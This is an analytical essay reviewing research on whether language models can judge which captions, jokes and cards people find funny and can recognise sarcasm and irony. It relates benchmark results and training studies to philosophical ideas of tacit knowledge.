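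Success on the new sayings might still come from remembered pairs of words, since most of them reuse a pair from an old saying. In one old saying, a nephew holds up a lantern to light the way for his uncle. "Uncle" sounds like "old" in Chinese, so the saying means "same as before". In the new version he holds a shield to guard his uncle, which gives "sticking to old ways". A model that had stored the link between "uncle" and "old" would have a good start, but it would still have to work out what a shield is for. The wrong options were meanings taken at random from other sayings, so some may have been easy to rule out.

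The students wrote 56 of their original 312 sayings without starting from an old one. A model's score on those 56 alone would be better evidence that it could follow a pun it had never seen in any form.

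## Predicting what people find funny, and how much of that judgement can be put into words

Two people can explain a joke equally well and still disagree about whether it is any good. One cartoon from the New Yorker's caption contest shows a giant amoeba overflowing its seat on a plane, while the man next to it says something to the woman by the window. Two of the suggested captions were "I guess that viral marketing works after all" and "This guy's wife lets him drink on the plane!" The first puns on "viral", and the second likens the sprawling amoeba to a drunk. Both jokes are easy to explain, but it is much harder to say why readers preferred the second.

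Asking a model which caption people preferred tests taste more directly than asking it to explain a joke. The model can't score well by repeating a theory of humour, and the votes determine the right answer even though the voters never gave their reasons. The model can still answer correctly by using a shortcut, such as favouring shorter captions, or because it saw the contest results in training.

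### From hand-made features to readers' votes

Each week the magazine's editors pick three finalists from the captions that readers send in, and readers choose the winner. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015) describes an early attempt to find the funny captions automatically. The researchers ranked captions by features such as originality, sentiment, concreteness and grammar, then paid people online to judge which of the top-ranked captions were funnier. People had to define each feature in advance, so this was an attempt to capture taste with explicit knowledge.

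*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) introduced a benchmark with a ranking test, in which a model sees a cartoon and two captions and has to choose the better one. The benchmark treats the preferences of *The New Yorker*'s editors and the voting public separately, because the two do not always like the same captions. Models of the time fell well short of people. Researchers still use the benchmark.

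### Training a model on cartoonists' advice

Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of the New Yorker, worked on Hessel's benchmark and later on *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (EMNLP 2026) with Hatice Merve Vural, Erkut Erdem and colleagues. They trained open models from the Qwen2.5-VL family, which accept pictures as well as text. The largest, with 72 billion weights, chose the caption readers preferred in 55.6 per cent of cases before training and 76.1 per cent after. Non-experts scored 65.6 per cent.

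The first of three training stages used 4,123 documents. About 71 per cent of the text came from podcasts about the caption contest, panel discussions, commentaries and books on writing captions. The rest was general text, included to keep the model from becoming too narrow.

In the second stage, the model learned from 5,163 worked analyses of captions for 736 cartoons. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the analyses using a template based on how experts work: describe the scene, find what is odd about it, work out who is speaking, and compare the captions. Three annotators corrected or rejected the analyses that automatic checks flagged, and GPT-4o rewrote the accepted ones to sound as if they came from someone looking at the picture.

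In the third stage, the model practised choosing captions and received a reward, R, for each attempt:

R = 0.4 × answer + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × picture + 0.2 × style

The answer score depended on picking the right caption, which in the ranking test was the one readers preferred. The format score depended on laying out the response correctly. A small model assigned the other two scores, which counted only when the answer was right. For the picture score, it checked whether the reasoning mentioned up to ten details of the cartoon. For the style score, it checked whether the chosen caption had an everyday phrase, effective punctuation, wordplay, a metaphor and a punchline at the end.

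The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The non-experts were 21 graduate students from the researchers' group, who answered 15 questions for each test, while the model was tested on 385 pairs of captions. The students were not a sample of New Yorker readers, and they had some familiarity with the subject. The expert, who scored 100 per cent, was a member of the research team with long professional experience of such captions, and may have remembered some of them.

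The researchers also used two harder tests based on large public votes. One paired a top-10 caption with one ranked about 1,000th, and the other paired a caption ranked in the 30s with one ranked just above 300th.

| | Readers' preferred caption | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or about 300th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| Expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
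| Qwen 72B before training | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen 72B after training | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |

The trained model did no better than chance on the hardest pairs, and everybody else did about the same. The expert scored 60 and 40 per cent. If the expert answered the same 15 questions as the students, those scores amount to nine and six right answers, so they are too uncertain to show much. They do fit the idea that editors and the public have different tastes. If so, a model that learned the public's taste perfectly would sometimes disagree with the cartoonists whose advice it read.

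### Separating the advice from the votes

If the gain came mainly from the cartoonists' advice, taste in captions would seem to be something people can largely put into words, whereas a gain mainly from the votes would mean the model had learned something the advice leaves out. The researchers trained a smaller version of the model, with 7 billion weights, on different combinations of the three stages. The table gives the smaller model's scores at picking the caption readers preferred.

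| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.1% |
| Documents | 51.7% |
| Worked analyses | 56.9% |
| Documents and analyses | 56.9% |
| Rewards | 59.0% |
| Documents and rewards | 52.0% |
| Analyses and rewards | 58.2% |
| All three | 64.4% |

Reading documents about captions, by itself, lowered the model's score. Ryle would have predicted that it wouldn't help, since a person can take in a lot of advice about wit without becoming witty. The documents helped only when the model also had analyses and rewards.

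A second set of runs started with the model that had both documents and analyses. Rewarding only the right answer and the format raised its score from 56.9 to 58.0 per cent. Adding the picture reward gave 60.8, adding the style reward instead gave 58.4, and adding both gave 64.4. Taken at face value, readers' votes added about one point at this stage, while the cartoonists' checklist and closer attention to the picture together added about six.

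These figures don't settle the matter, partly because the votes had already entered the training in the second stage. There, DeepSeek-R1 could be given the right answer and told to support it with strong reasoning. The analysis of the amoeba cartoon reads as if this happened. It describes the "viral" pun as clever and witty, but rates the drunk as funnier because the image is more immediate. Someone who had to defend the other caption could have written an equally good paragraph.

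The differences are also small compared with the noise. With 385 pairs, the standard error of a score is about 2.4 points, and the researchers report a single run of each model. When they gave the answer, picture and style rewards equal weight, the full training produced a score of 59.7 instead of 64.4. They chose the reward weights by comparing scores on the same tests they report, which tends to inflate the best score. No run trained the model on votes alone, which would have separated the effect of the votes from that of the advice. The researchers did not repeat these experiments on the 72-billion-weight model, whose gain of 20 points was more than twice as large.

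Explaining the task in the prompt did much less than training. Asking the untrained 7-billion-weight model to reason step by step left its score almost unchanged at 55.3 per cent, and showing it worked examples lowered the score to 51.7 per cent. So the model could not get from a few pages of instruction what it gained from training.

One example shows how a checklist can mislead a model. In a cartoon of a clothes shop for predators, a wolf tries on a sheepskin suit in front of a mirror. The two captions were "They say cliche- I say classic" and "You're gonna KILL in that outfit." The model chose the second because it found a compliment, a threat and a pun in it. The expert preferred the first, because a wolf in sheep's clothing is the most obvious disguise and the only one that will work on sheep. The second caption has more wordplay, which the style reward favours, but the first fits this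 wolf much better.

### Choosing the funniest card

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest, and often the rudest, card in their hand. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) had five models play 4,947 rounds that people had already played online. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each saw the same sentence and ten cards as the human player and had to name the funniest card without reasoning first. The researchers asked about each round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

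The models chose the same card as the player in 13 to 18 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A much simpler method, which ignored the sentence and picked whichever card had won most often in 84,110 other rounds, did better than any of the models, matching the player 19.1 per cent of the time. A program trained on those rounds that also used the text of the cards reached only 19.8 per cent.

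These low scores don't show that the models have poor taste, because each round records only one player's choice. Nobody knows how often two people would agree, so the highest achievable score might not be far above 20 per cent. New Yorker votes average out the personal quirks that affect a single player's choice. The comparison with the simple method is more informative, because it shows that the models had not learned which cards this group of players tends to like. A regular player could probably learn that by watching what gets a laugh over a few evenings, without being able to state a rule.

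The models had consistent preferences of their own. When they saw the same round twice, each chose the same card 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Pairs of models agreed in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, more often than any model agreed with the players. Four of the five chose more cards about bodies and sex than people did, while GPT-5.2 chose fewer about sex. All five chose fewer cards about politics and identity than people did. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training steers models away from the transgressive jokes that make the game funny.

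Some of this consistency had nothing to do with humour. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured whichever card came third, and Grok 4 favoured the last. A formula that used only the topics and positions of the cards, and not the sentence, predicted Grok 4's choice in 36 per cent of rounds. It predicted GPT-5.2's choice in only 17 per cent, so GPT-5.2's choices must have depended on more than preferences for certain topics and positions.

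### Three ways of predicting a vote

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much of a group's taste can be written down, which neither the caption study nor the card game shows. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, in humour, fiction, journalism, law, academic research, mathematics and coding. The humour included about 384,000 jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes, half of them popular with voters and half not.

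For each kind of text, they built three predictors and compared them:

- The programs are fixed procedures that compute something from the text. For stories, one program scored the paragraphing and whether the density of verbs rose towards the end.
- The written criteria are descriptions in words that a language model applies as a judge. For stories, they included whether the rhythm holds when somebody reads the text aloud. This predictor could also use the programs.
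- The full model learns from the texts and the votes directly. It also sees the scores from the programs and criteria, so it should do at least as well as they do.

The researchers found the criteria by showing language models popular and unpopular texts and asking what set them apart. They turned each suggestion into a program and an instruction for the judge, and refined both. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to predict the votes from the scores alone. For the full model, they trained the same Llama on both the scores and the text.

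They compared the predictors by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a random preferred item a higher score than a random rejected one:

AUC = P(score of a preferred item > score of a rejected item)

Suppose two popular jokes get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones get 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a popular joke with an unpopular one. The popular joke has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is three out of four, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

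Because guessing already earns 0.5, the researchers measured how far each predictor rises above it. The articulated share is the part of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture:

articulated share = (AUC of the written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

In predicting votes on stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the written criteria had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model had 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria achieved 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57 per cent, of the full model's improvement over chance. Spangher and colleagues call the other 43 per cent the articulability gap, meaning whatever the full model could learn from the text and the votes but the criteria could not express.

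A gap like this could simply mean that the researchers had not thought of enough criteria. To check, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. If most of the criteria suggested in the latest round of searching are ones that earlier rounds had already found, few can be left. The formula for the value of the missing criteria is

missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

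where G is the improvement from the latest round and μ is the share of its suggestions that were new. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668.

The researchers also checked whether the full model was relying on clues unrelated to humour. A joke might do well because of the time of day it was posted, for example, and a model could infer that time from the text. To test their checks, they planted false clues, such as a footnote mark added to 55 per cent of the popular jokes and 15 per cent of the unpopular ones, and the checks caught all of them. For stories, correcting for up to 70 misleading features lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, which still left a gap of 34 to 43 per cent.

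### What 85 per cent of a sense of humour means

The written criteria captured about 85 per cent of the predictable preference in votes on r/Jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. They remark in a footnote, "It seems jokes truly *can* be explained in words." Across the humour tasks, programs captured only 34 per cent of what the written criteria captured, the lowest figure of the seven fields.

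Suppose, for illustration, that the full model had an AUC of 0.70 on a set of jokes, 0.20 above guessing. The criteria would achieve 85 per cent of that gain, or 0.17, for an AUC of 0.67. The programs would achieve 34 per cent of the 0.17, for an AUC of about 0.56. Out of 100 pairs of jokes, the full model would put about 70 in the right order, the criteria 67 and the programs 56. These figures are rough, since the 85 per cent is for r/Jokes alone and the 34 per cent is for humour as a whole.

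The programs come closest to explicit knowledge because, like the schemata of the riddle program JAPE-1, they give the same result whoever runs them. Written criteria work only if the reader, here a language model, understands them. One of the two strongest criteria for r/Jokes was misdirection and reveal, with an AUC of 0.607 by itself. To apply it, a judge must already be able to recognise when a joke leads the audience one way and then turns.

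This is Ryle's regress again, because a maxim doesn't contain the skill of applying it. "Misdirection" is a useful label for something the judge learned in pretraining, from millions of examples that nobody had reduced to a rule. The 85 per cent therefore shows that words are enough to direct a capable judge to most of what voters like, but not that the words contain the knowledge.

The strongest criterion, with an AUC of 0.613, was "virality/shareability". To score a joke on it, the judge has to guess how many people will enjoy the joke enough to pass it on, which is nearly the question that the criteria were supposed to help answer. Spangher and colleagues suggest that language models know enough about how people behave online to make such guesses, and conclude that whether a preference counts as articulable depends on the judge.

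Every rule needs a capable reader, and even a program that counts paragraphs relies on somebody's idea of a paragraph. But rules differ in how much judgement they need. Anyone can learn to count paragraphs in a minute, while recognising a good misdirection takes something much closer to a sense of humour. For jokes, the drop from written criteria to programs gives a rough idea of how large this difference is. It may exaggerate the difference, because the programs were only as good as the language models that wrote them.

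The 85 per cent also depends on how good the full model is. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights, is small by the standards of 2026. If a better model raised the full AUC in the made-up example from 0.70 to 0.75 and the criteria stayed at 0.67, the articulated share would fall from 85 to 68 per cent. A better judge might also raise the criteria's AUC, but Spangher and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would add at most 0.031.

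The criteria are also not enough without the votes, because they don't specify how much misdirection matters compared with, for instance, brevity. Llama learned that from the votes, so a comedian who received only the list would have less information than the predictor had.

### Gaps, crowds and tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues say that they have only ruled out other explanations for a gap one at a time, and have not shown that it measures tacit knowledge as Polanyi or Collins described it. They use the word "gap" to avoid claiming more. They also leave open whether the full model, if it has learned some tacit knowledge, has learned all that people have.

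A skill may involve a lot of tacit knowledge even when the gap is small, because the judge may supply that knowledge, as it seems to with jokes. So the articulated share doesn't measure how much of a skill is explicit.

There is better evidence that the gap contains real preference and not just noise. In several fields, people had chosen one text from a group, such as one story among those written for the same prompt. When the full model and the criteria picked different stories, people had chosen the full model's pick about 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

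For each task, two human annotators also examined 50 texts that scored much higher with the full model than with the criteria. They found that many were clearly written, had a twist or did something new. They could recognise and name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. This is about the closest the study comes to evidence that people know more than they can put into words.

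The gap tends to be larger when more people take part in the judgement (rank correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks). Choices by expert editors and prize committees were the easiest to put into words, and votes by large communities were the hardest. For stories, written criteria captured everything the full model could predict about which appeared on expert best-of lists, but only 57 per cent of what it could predict about readers' votes.

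Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community and which people acquire by taking part. The link is plausible but loose. A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the difference for academic papers was small (a share of 64 per cent for prizes and 58 per cent for citations). Jokes on r/Jokes have a very large audience but a small gap. Collins's idea also concerns membership of a community rather than audience size. An editor with 20 years at the New Yorker has plenty of collective knowledge, but a million strangers clicking on a headline may have little in common.

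A crowd might also be hard to describe because it mixes groups with opposite tastes. Fans of dark comedy and fans of slapstick could each follow simple rules that cancel out when their votes are averaged. The researchers tested this by writing separate criteria for subgroups in eight tasks, but the separate criteria did not close the gap.

### Putting experts' habits into words

If a language model can find criteria that explain what voters like, it might also be able to describe what skilled people do but don't put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutors. They used 700 short conversations in which a tutor responds to a child's mistake, each with one reply by a novice and one by an expert.

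Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their account into three steps: work out what kind of error the child made, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It listed eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort first and ending with encouragement.

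They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them one set of steps or none, and asked them to reply to children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the experts' own account, they scored 0.43 below. With the steps that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, they scored 0.09 above, roughly level with the experts.

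GPT-4o scored the replies, and it might favour advice that a model wrote. But eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their ordering agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Model-written steps also beat the experts' account when Claude models did the whole experiment, with a model in place of the novices.

GPT-4o's steps led to better replies than the experts' when it had many conversations to learn from, but not when it had only one to three. Replies based on steps from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, were no better than replies with no guidance. This fits the lesson from the joke criteria, that the usefulness of written advice depends on the reader's ability to use it.

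It is less clear that the knowledge was tacit in a deep sense. Most of the novices' advantage over those who had the experts' account came from sounding more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. An instruction such as "Begin by acknowledging the effort" is easy to put into words, and the experts' account did mention encouraging the student, but as one option in a long list. Replies based on general tutoring tips from a college website scored about as well overall as those based on the eight steps, though they were less useful to the child. In Collins's terms, most of this looks like relational tacit knowledge, which people could have described but had not.

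Cho and colleagues suggest testing creative work next. For jokes, the equivalent experiment would be to give beginners the criteria for r/Jokes and see whether their jokes got more votes. The advice would probably help them less than it helped the tutors, because a beginner can follow "start by praising the attempt" almost word for word but would still have to work out most of the joke after reading "use misdirection".

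## Sarcasm and the background knowledge it depends on

Like a beginner following advice on jokes, someone who reads a sarcastic remark has to supply much of what the words leave out. This is the starting point for an argument that understanding sarcasm takes tacit knowledge:

1. The words of a sarcastic remark do not settle what the speaker means, because another speaker could say the same words sincerely.
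2. To work out the meaning, a hearer needs facts about the situation, norms about what people welcome or resent, and some sense of the speaker.
3. Nobody can list all of this in advance, because a new situation can make almost any fact matter.
4. So anyone who reads sarcasm reliably knows more than any stated rule contains.

The argument applies to models as well as people if models recognise sarcasm reliably. It would be weaker if surface cues such as exaggeration, or a long list of rules, were enough to recognise it.

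### A rule for one remark

Suppose we want a rule for deciding whether somebody who says "Lovely weather for a picnic" is being sarcastic. An obvious first attempt is to count the remark as sarcastic if it is raining.

The rule fails in a heatwave. At 41 degrees under a clear sky the remark is probably sarcastic, so we widen the rule to cover any weather that is bad for a picnic. But a man who has been in a windowless office since breakfast may make the remark by mistake, so we add that the speaker must know the weather is bad. Then a holiday rep who knows it is pouring says it over the phone to guests who have not yet set off. That is a lie, so the speaker must also expect the hearer to know what the weather is like.

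The rule still misjudges a family that picnics under a tarpaulin all year and likes the sound of rain on it. If we add that the speaker must dislike the weather, the rule misjudges a father who makes the remark to cheer up his children as they eat sandwiches in the car. He is being ironic, but he isn't mocking anyone. He would be sarcastic if he said it to the brother-in-law who insisted on this date.

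Each repair to the rule added a new kind of knowledge, from the temperature to the history of a family argument. A patient person might keep making repairs until nobody could think of another exception, but the result would be a very long rule for one remark.

Using the definition of sarcasm as the rule would avoid the exceptions, but only someone who can already tell when a speaker is mocking somebody could apply that rule. This is Ryle's regress again.

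### Three accounts of what the hearer does

The philosopher H. P. Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, which includes following maxims such as being truthful, relevant and clear. When a speaker openly breaks a maxim, the hearer assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for another meaning. The brother-in-law hears an obvious falsehood about the weather, rules out a mistake and a lie, and concludes that the father means the opposite.

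This account is incomplete because the brother-in-law also has to notice that he is being blamed. He can see the rain, so "the weather is bad" would tell him nothing new. The account also doesn't easily fit the parent at the door of the wrecked bedroom, whose "I do love a tidy room" is true. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance theory*, question Grice's view that hearers rely on broken maxims.

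In Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber's own account, an ironic speaker echoes a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to people in general, and tacitly dissociates herself from it (Wilson 2006, *The pragmatics of verbal irony*). In the car, the father is echoing what his brother-in-law said when he chose the date. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, used a reading test to compare this account with the traditional one, in which an ironic remark means the opposite of its words. Only the echo account requires something earlier for the speaker to echo. They concluded that the traditional theory was inadequate.

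Critics object that it is often unclear what the speaker is echoing. *Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998) nevertheless defends the view that all verbal irony is an echo. If nobody had predicted good weather, the father might be echoing the hope people generally have that the weather will be good for a picnic. This answers the objection, but the hearer then has to know what people generally hope for.

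Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, proposed instead that the speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an audience that doesn't know better, and that the hearer is supposed to see through the pretence. Giora (1995), in *On Irony and Negation*, gives the example of a guest at a terrible party who says "What a lovely party!" The guest pretends to be someone silly enough to mean it, and the person addressed enjoys recognising the pretence. Giora, however, prefers to see irony as a kind of negation without a word such as "not". Defenders of the echo account have replied that pretence describes parody better than irony.

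All three accounts describe what a hearer looks for, but not how the hearer finds it. In Grice's account, the hearer must know which statements are too obviously false to be sincere. In the other two, the hearer must recognise either whose opinion the speaker is echoing or what kind of foolish person she is imitating.

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested models on 520 multiple-choice questions about short scenes, 125 of them on irony. In one scene, Samantha calls her fiancé innocent, and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The model has to choose why he said it. Adding a short summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised every model's score by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. The gain was clearest on irony, where it brought GPT-4o up to the human level.

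Naming an unrelated theory, such as graph theory, tended to lower the scores. Merely naming Grice's theory raised them a little. Naming an invented theory, in which the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing, also raised them, often by more than naming Grice's did.

A summary of Grice contains nothing about fiancés or saints, so the models must already have known about them. The summary presumably got the models to use that knowledge, much as written criteria did for the model that judged jokes.

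Barbour (2025), in *Irony Machines*, explains why no account of this kind could be complete. The critic Wayne Booth pointed out that any evidence of a writer's irony might itself be ironic, and so on without end. For Booth, the reader has to learn where to stop. Barbour also discusses John Searle, who thought that conventions link what a sentence means to what its speaker means, against a background of shared understanding. Barbour argues that people would have to learn these conventions and follow them largely unconsciously, which is close to calling them tacit knowledge.

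### Whether the wording is enough

Barbour doubts that a model could learn to read irony. A model learns from what people say, and he asks how any calculation on that material could recover what they leave unsaid. One answer is that other people often state what a speaker leaves unsaid. Somebody complains online about a wet picnic, or replies to a sarcastic post with "Well, you picked the date." A model's training text contains millions of remarks like these.

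Another possibility is that readers seldom need to know what is left unsaid, because the wording shows that the writer is being sarcastic. Before large language models, researchers collected posts with the hashtag #sarcasm, or with the "/s" that Reddit users add to mark sarcasm, and looked for patterns in their wording. Barbour grants that this worked remarkably well for crude sarcasm.

Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, compare results on 3,406 comments from Reddit's politics forum, half of them sarcastic. Writers tagged their own sarcastic comments, and the test is to detect which comments had the tag.

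| Reader | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, without training on such comments | 70% |
| A program that counts pairs of neighbouring words, after training | 77% |
| Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, after training | 83.5% |
| People, on average | 83% |
| Majority vote of five people | 85% |

The word-pair program beat GPT-4 and came within six points of the average person, though it does not model what comments mean. It had the advantage of training on 13,668 labelled comments, whereas GPT-4 was given none. Even so, much of the sarcasm on this forum seems recognisable from its wording. If "reading sarcasm" means only labelling it, the argument's claim that a hearer needs background knowledge is therefore too strong.

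Understanding sarcasm takes more than labelling it. In one of Gole and Miranskyy's sample prompts, two users look forward to the president's next event, and a third replies, "Oh, the suspense is killing me!" A program might label this sarcastic because of the "Oh" and the exclamation mark. But a reader needs to know something about the president, the forum or the writer to tell whether the writer finds the president predictable or the other two users ridiculous.

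Cues to sarcasm can also mislead. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, note that "Yeah, right" can express agreement or scorn, and that no keyword always signals sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes one method that tended to treat any hashtag as a sign of sarcasm. Another method missed the sarcasm in a post about a Pennsylvania welcome centre that was "hopping today", which readers can recognise only if they know how quiet such places usually are.

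### Who decides what counts as sarcastic

To score a model, researchers need to know which remarks are sarcastic, and they find out in different ways. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) describes six collections of remarks. For iSarcasm, Twitter users supplied their own sarcastic and sincere tweets. For another collection, linguistics students judged tweets that researchers had found through irony-related hashtags. Paid online workers labelled three sets of comments from a debating forum, and three undergraduates labelled sentences from Reddit.

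The writer of a remark knows whether she meant it sarcastically, but a stranger labelling it can only go by how it reads to him. If the sarcasm depends on something the stranger doesn't know, he will probably label the remark sincere, and a model that correctly reads it as sarcastic will be marked wrong.

Yi and colleagues trained older language models on one collection and tested them on another. BERT scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect, when both training and testing used the hashtag tweets. Its scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.61 when either the training or the test data came from a different collection. It did much better when trained on one of the three debating-forum sets and tested on another, scoring between 0.64 and 0.79. Those sets share a website and a group of labellers, which suggests that BERT had learned the habits of particular writers and labellers more than irony in general.

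Labels that come from "/s" have a different problem, which is that they miss unmarked sarcasm. Gole and Miranskyy report that the full Reddit collection has 533 million comments, of which 1.3 million carry the mark, and that about 2 per cent of the collection is sarcastic without it. If that rate holds throughout, more than ten million sarcastic comments have no mark, about eight times as many as have one. People probably add "/s" when they fear that readers will miss the sarcasm. Remarks between people who understand one another well don't need it, so the labels largely miss the sarcasm that relies most on shared background.

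Some tests of sarcasm deliberately exclude remarks that require factual knowledge. SNARKS, a set of 362 statements, does this and also omits the conversation that led up to each remark. A high score on it would therefore be weak evidence that a model has the background knowledge in question.

### Tests of sarcasm and irony in models

SarcasmBench (2024) compared language models on classifying texts as sarcastic or not. The same year, Strachan and colleagues included irony in a theory-of-mind study, which tested whether models can work out what people think and intend. Their study is one of several that reported strong results for the leading models in English.

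*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) requires finer judgements because it divides sarcasm into seven types. It uses MUStARD, a set of 690 scenes from television shows, about half of which contain a sarcastic line. Four annotators sorted the lines into the seven types or "not sarcastic". In polite sarcasm, a speaker might praise an "interesting" outfit, and in brooding sarcasm, a speaker might say, "Sure, I'd love to stay late again". A label stood if three annotators agreed on it, and otherwise the group discussed the line and voted.

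Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 57.1 per cent, when it reasoned step by step. This is not much better than always answering "not sarcastic", which would be right about half the time. Claude correctly identified 91 per cent of the lines that were not sarcastic, but only 10 per cent of the polite sarcasm and 6 per cent of the brooding sarcasm.

People found these distinctions hard too. A fifth annotator, who labelled everything separately, matched the agreed label for 57 per cent of the polite lines and 39 per cent of the brooding ones. Tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out, probably distinguishes some of the types. So the test partly measures how well a model applies seven definitions, which is a different skill from seeing what a speaker means.

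A more informative mistake involves a scene from *The Big Bang Theory* in which Howard tells somebody to stay quiet, answers a call from Raj, and claims that his wife has just taken the dog out. Raj asks whether they went down Liars' Lane, and explains that it is "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" Every model labelled this as obnoxious sarcasm. But Howard appears to be lying, so Raj means what he says. The models seem to have reacted to Raj's exaggeration without taking Howard's lie into account.

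A November 2026 test gives a better picture of recent models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on several kinds of implied meaning in English and Mandarin Chinese. Some of the irony questions used short scenes that researchers had written for the purpose, and others used dialogue from *The Big Bang Theory* or the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*. The model had to choose what the speaker meant, usually from four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Ten native speakers of each language answered the television questions.

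| | Written scenes, English | Television, English | Television, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | not tested | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.3% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3% | 48.3% | 35.0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the average native speaker in both languages, but only by one or two of the about 20 television questions on irony in each. It may also have seen the scripts in training. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names, but they kept the dialogue. But a script doesn't state what an ironic line means, so remembering it would not be enough to answer the question.

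When models misread irony, they tended to take the words literally. On the written scenes, literal readings made up more than 84 per cent of their irony errors in both languages. On the Chinese television scenes, literal readings made up 76 per cent of the models' irony errors and 15 per cent of people's, though the people made only about 20 errors in total.

Prompting the models to consider what the speaker was thinking reduced the share of literal errors. On the written scenes, though, many of the remaining errors shifted to other wrong readings. A reader who knows that a remark is not literal still has to work out what it means.

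The researchers turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, then compared direct answers with two kinds of prompted reasoning. Averaged over all the English tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93.5 per cent when it answered directly, 93.3 when it reasoned step by step, and 91.8 when it first considered the speaker's state of mind. The model did not need to spell anything out to get the answer, as one would expect of tacit knowledge. Spelling things out did help GPT-5.1 with altered puns, which it rejected far more often when it had to name the words involved. The weaker Llama models also gained from considering the speaker's state of mind, so the pattern does not hold for all models.

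### Changing the shared background

If reading sarcasm depends on shared background, a model should do worse on sarcasm from places that its training text covers less well. *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) tested this with 150 sarcastic texts in each of three varieties of English. The Australian and Indian texts came from the BESSTIE collection and the American ones from FLUTE. The researchers give "The sun is out and I am at work yay" as an example of a local remark, and suggest that Indian readers may not take it as sarcastic. Both this remark and "Lovely weather for a picnic" rely on a norm that sunshine is a treat.

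Two open models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and the smaller Llama 3.2, had to decide whether each text was sarcastic and explain why, or answer that they needed more context. With a plain prompt, Gemma recognised the sarcasm in 97 per cent of the American texts, 70 per cent of the Australian and 59 per cent of the Indian. Llama scored 61, 55 and 49 per cent. The Australian texts averaged 48 words and the Indian ones 14, so some of the gap may come from the kind of text rather than nationality.

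The researchers tried two ways of supplying the missing background. Telling Gemma where a text came from made little difference: it scored 72 per cent on the Australian texts and 61 per cent on the Indian ones. Letting it search the web raised the Indian score to 85 per cent but the Australian score only to 74 per cent.

Gemma's errors show why the search helped one set so much more. The table shows how many texts out of 150 Gemma failed to recognise as sarcastic.

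| | Australian, plain prompt | Australian, web search | Indian, plain prompt | Indian, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "needs context" | 9 | 1 | 43 | 4 |
| Answered "not sarcastic" | 36 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

Searching removed nearly all the cases in which Gemma identified a gap in its knowledge, but didn't reduce the number of sarcastic remarks it took as sincere. Facts are explicit knowledge, which a reader who notices a gap can look up. The ability to notice that a cheerful remark is odd enough to need looking up is harder to supply and a better candidate for tacit knowledge.

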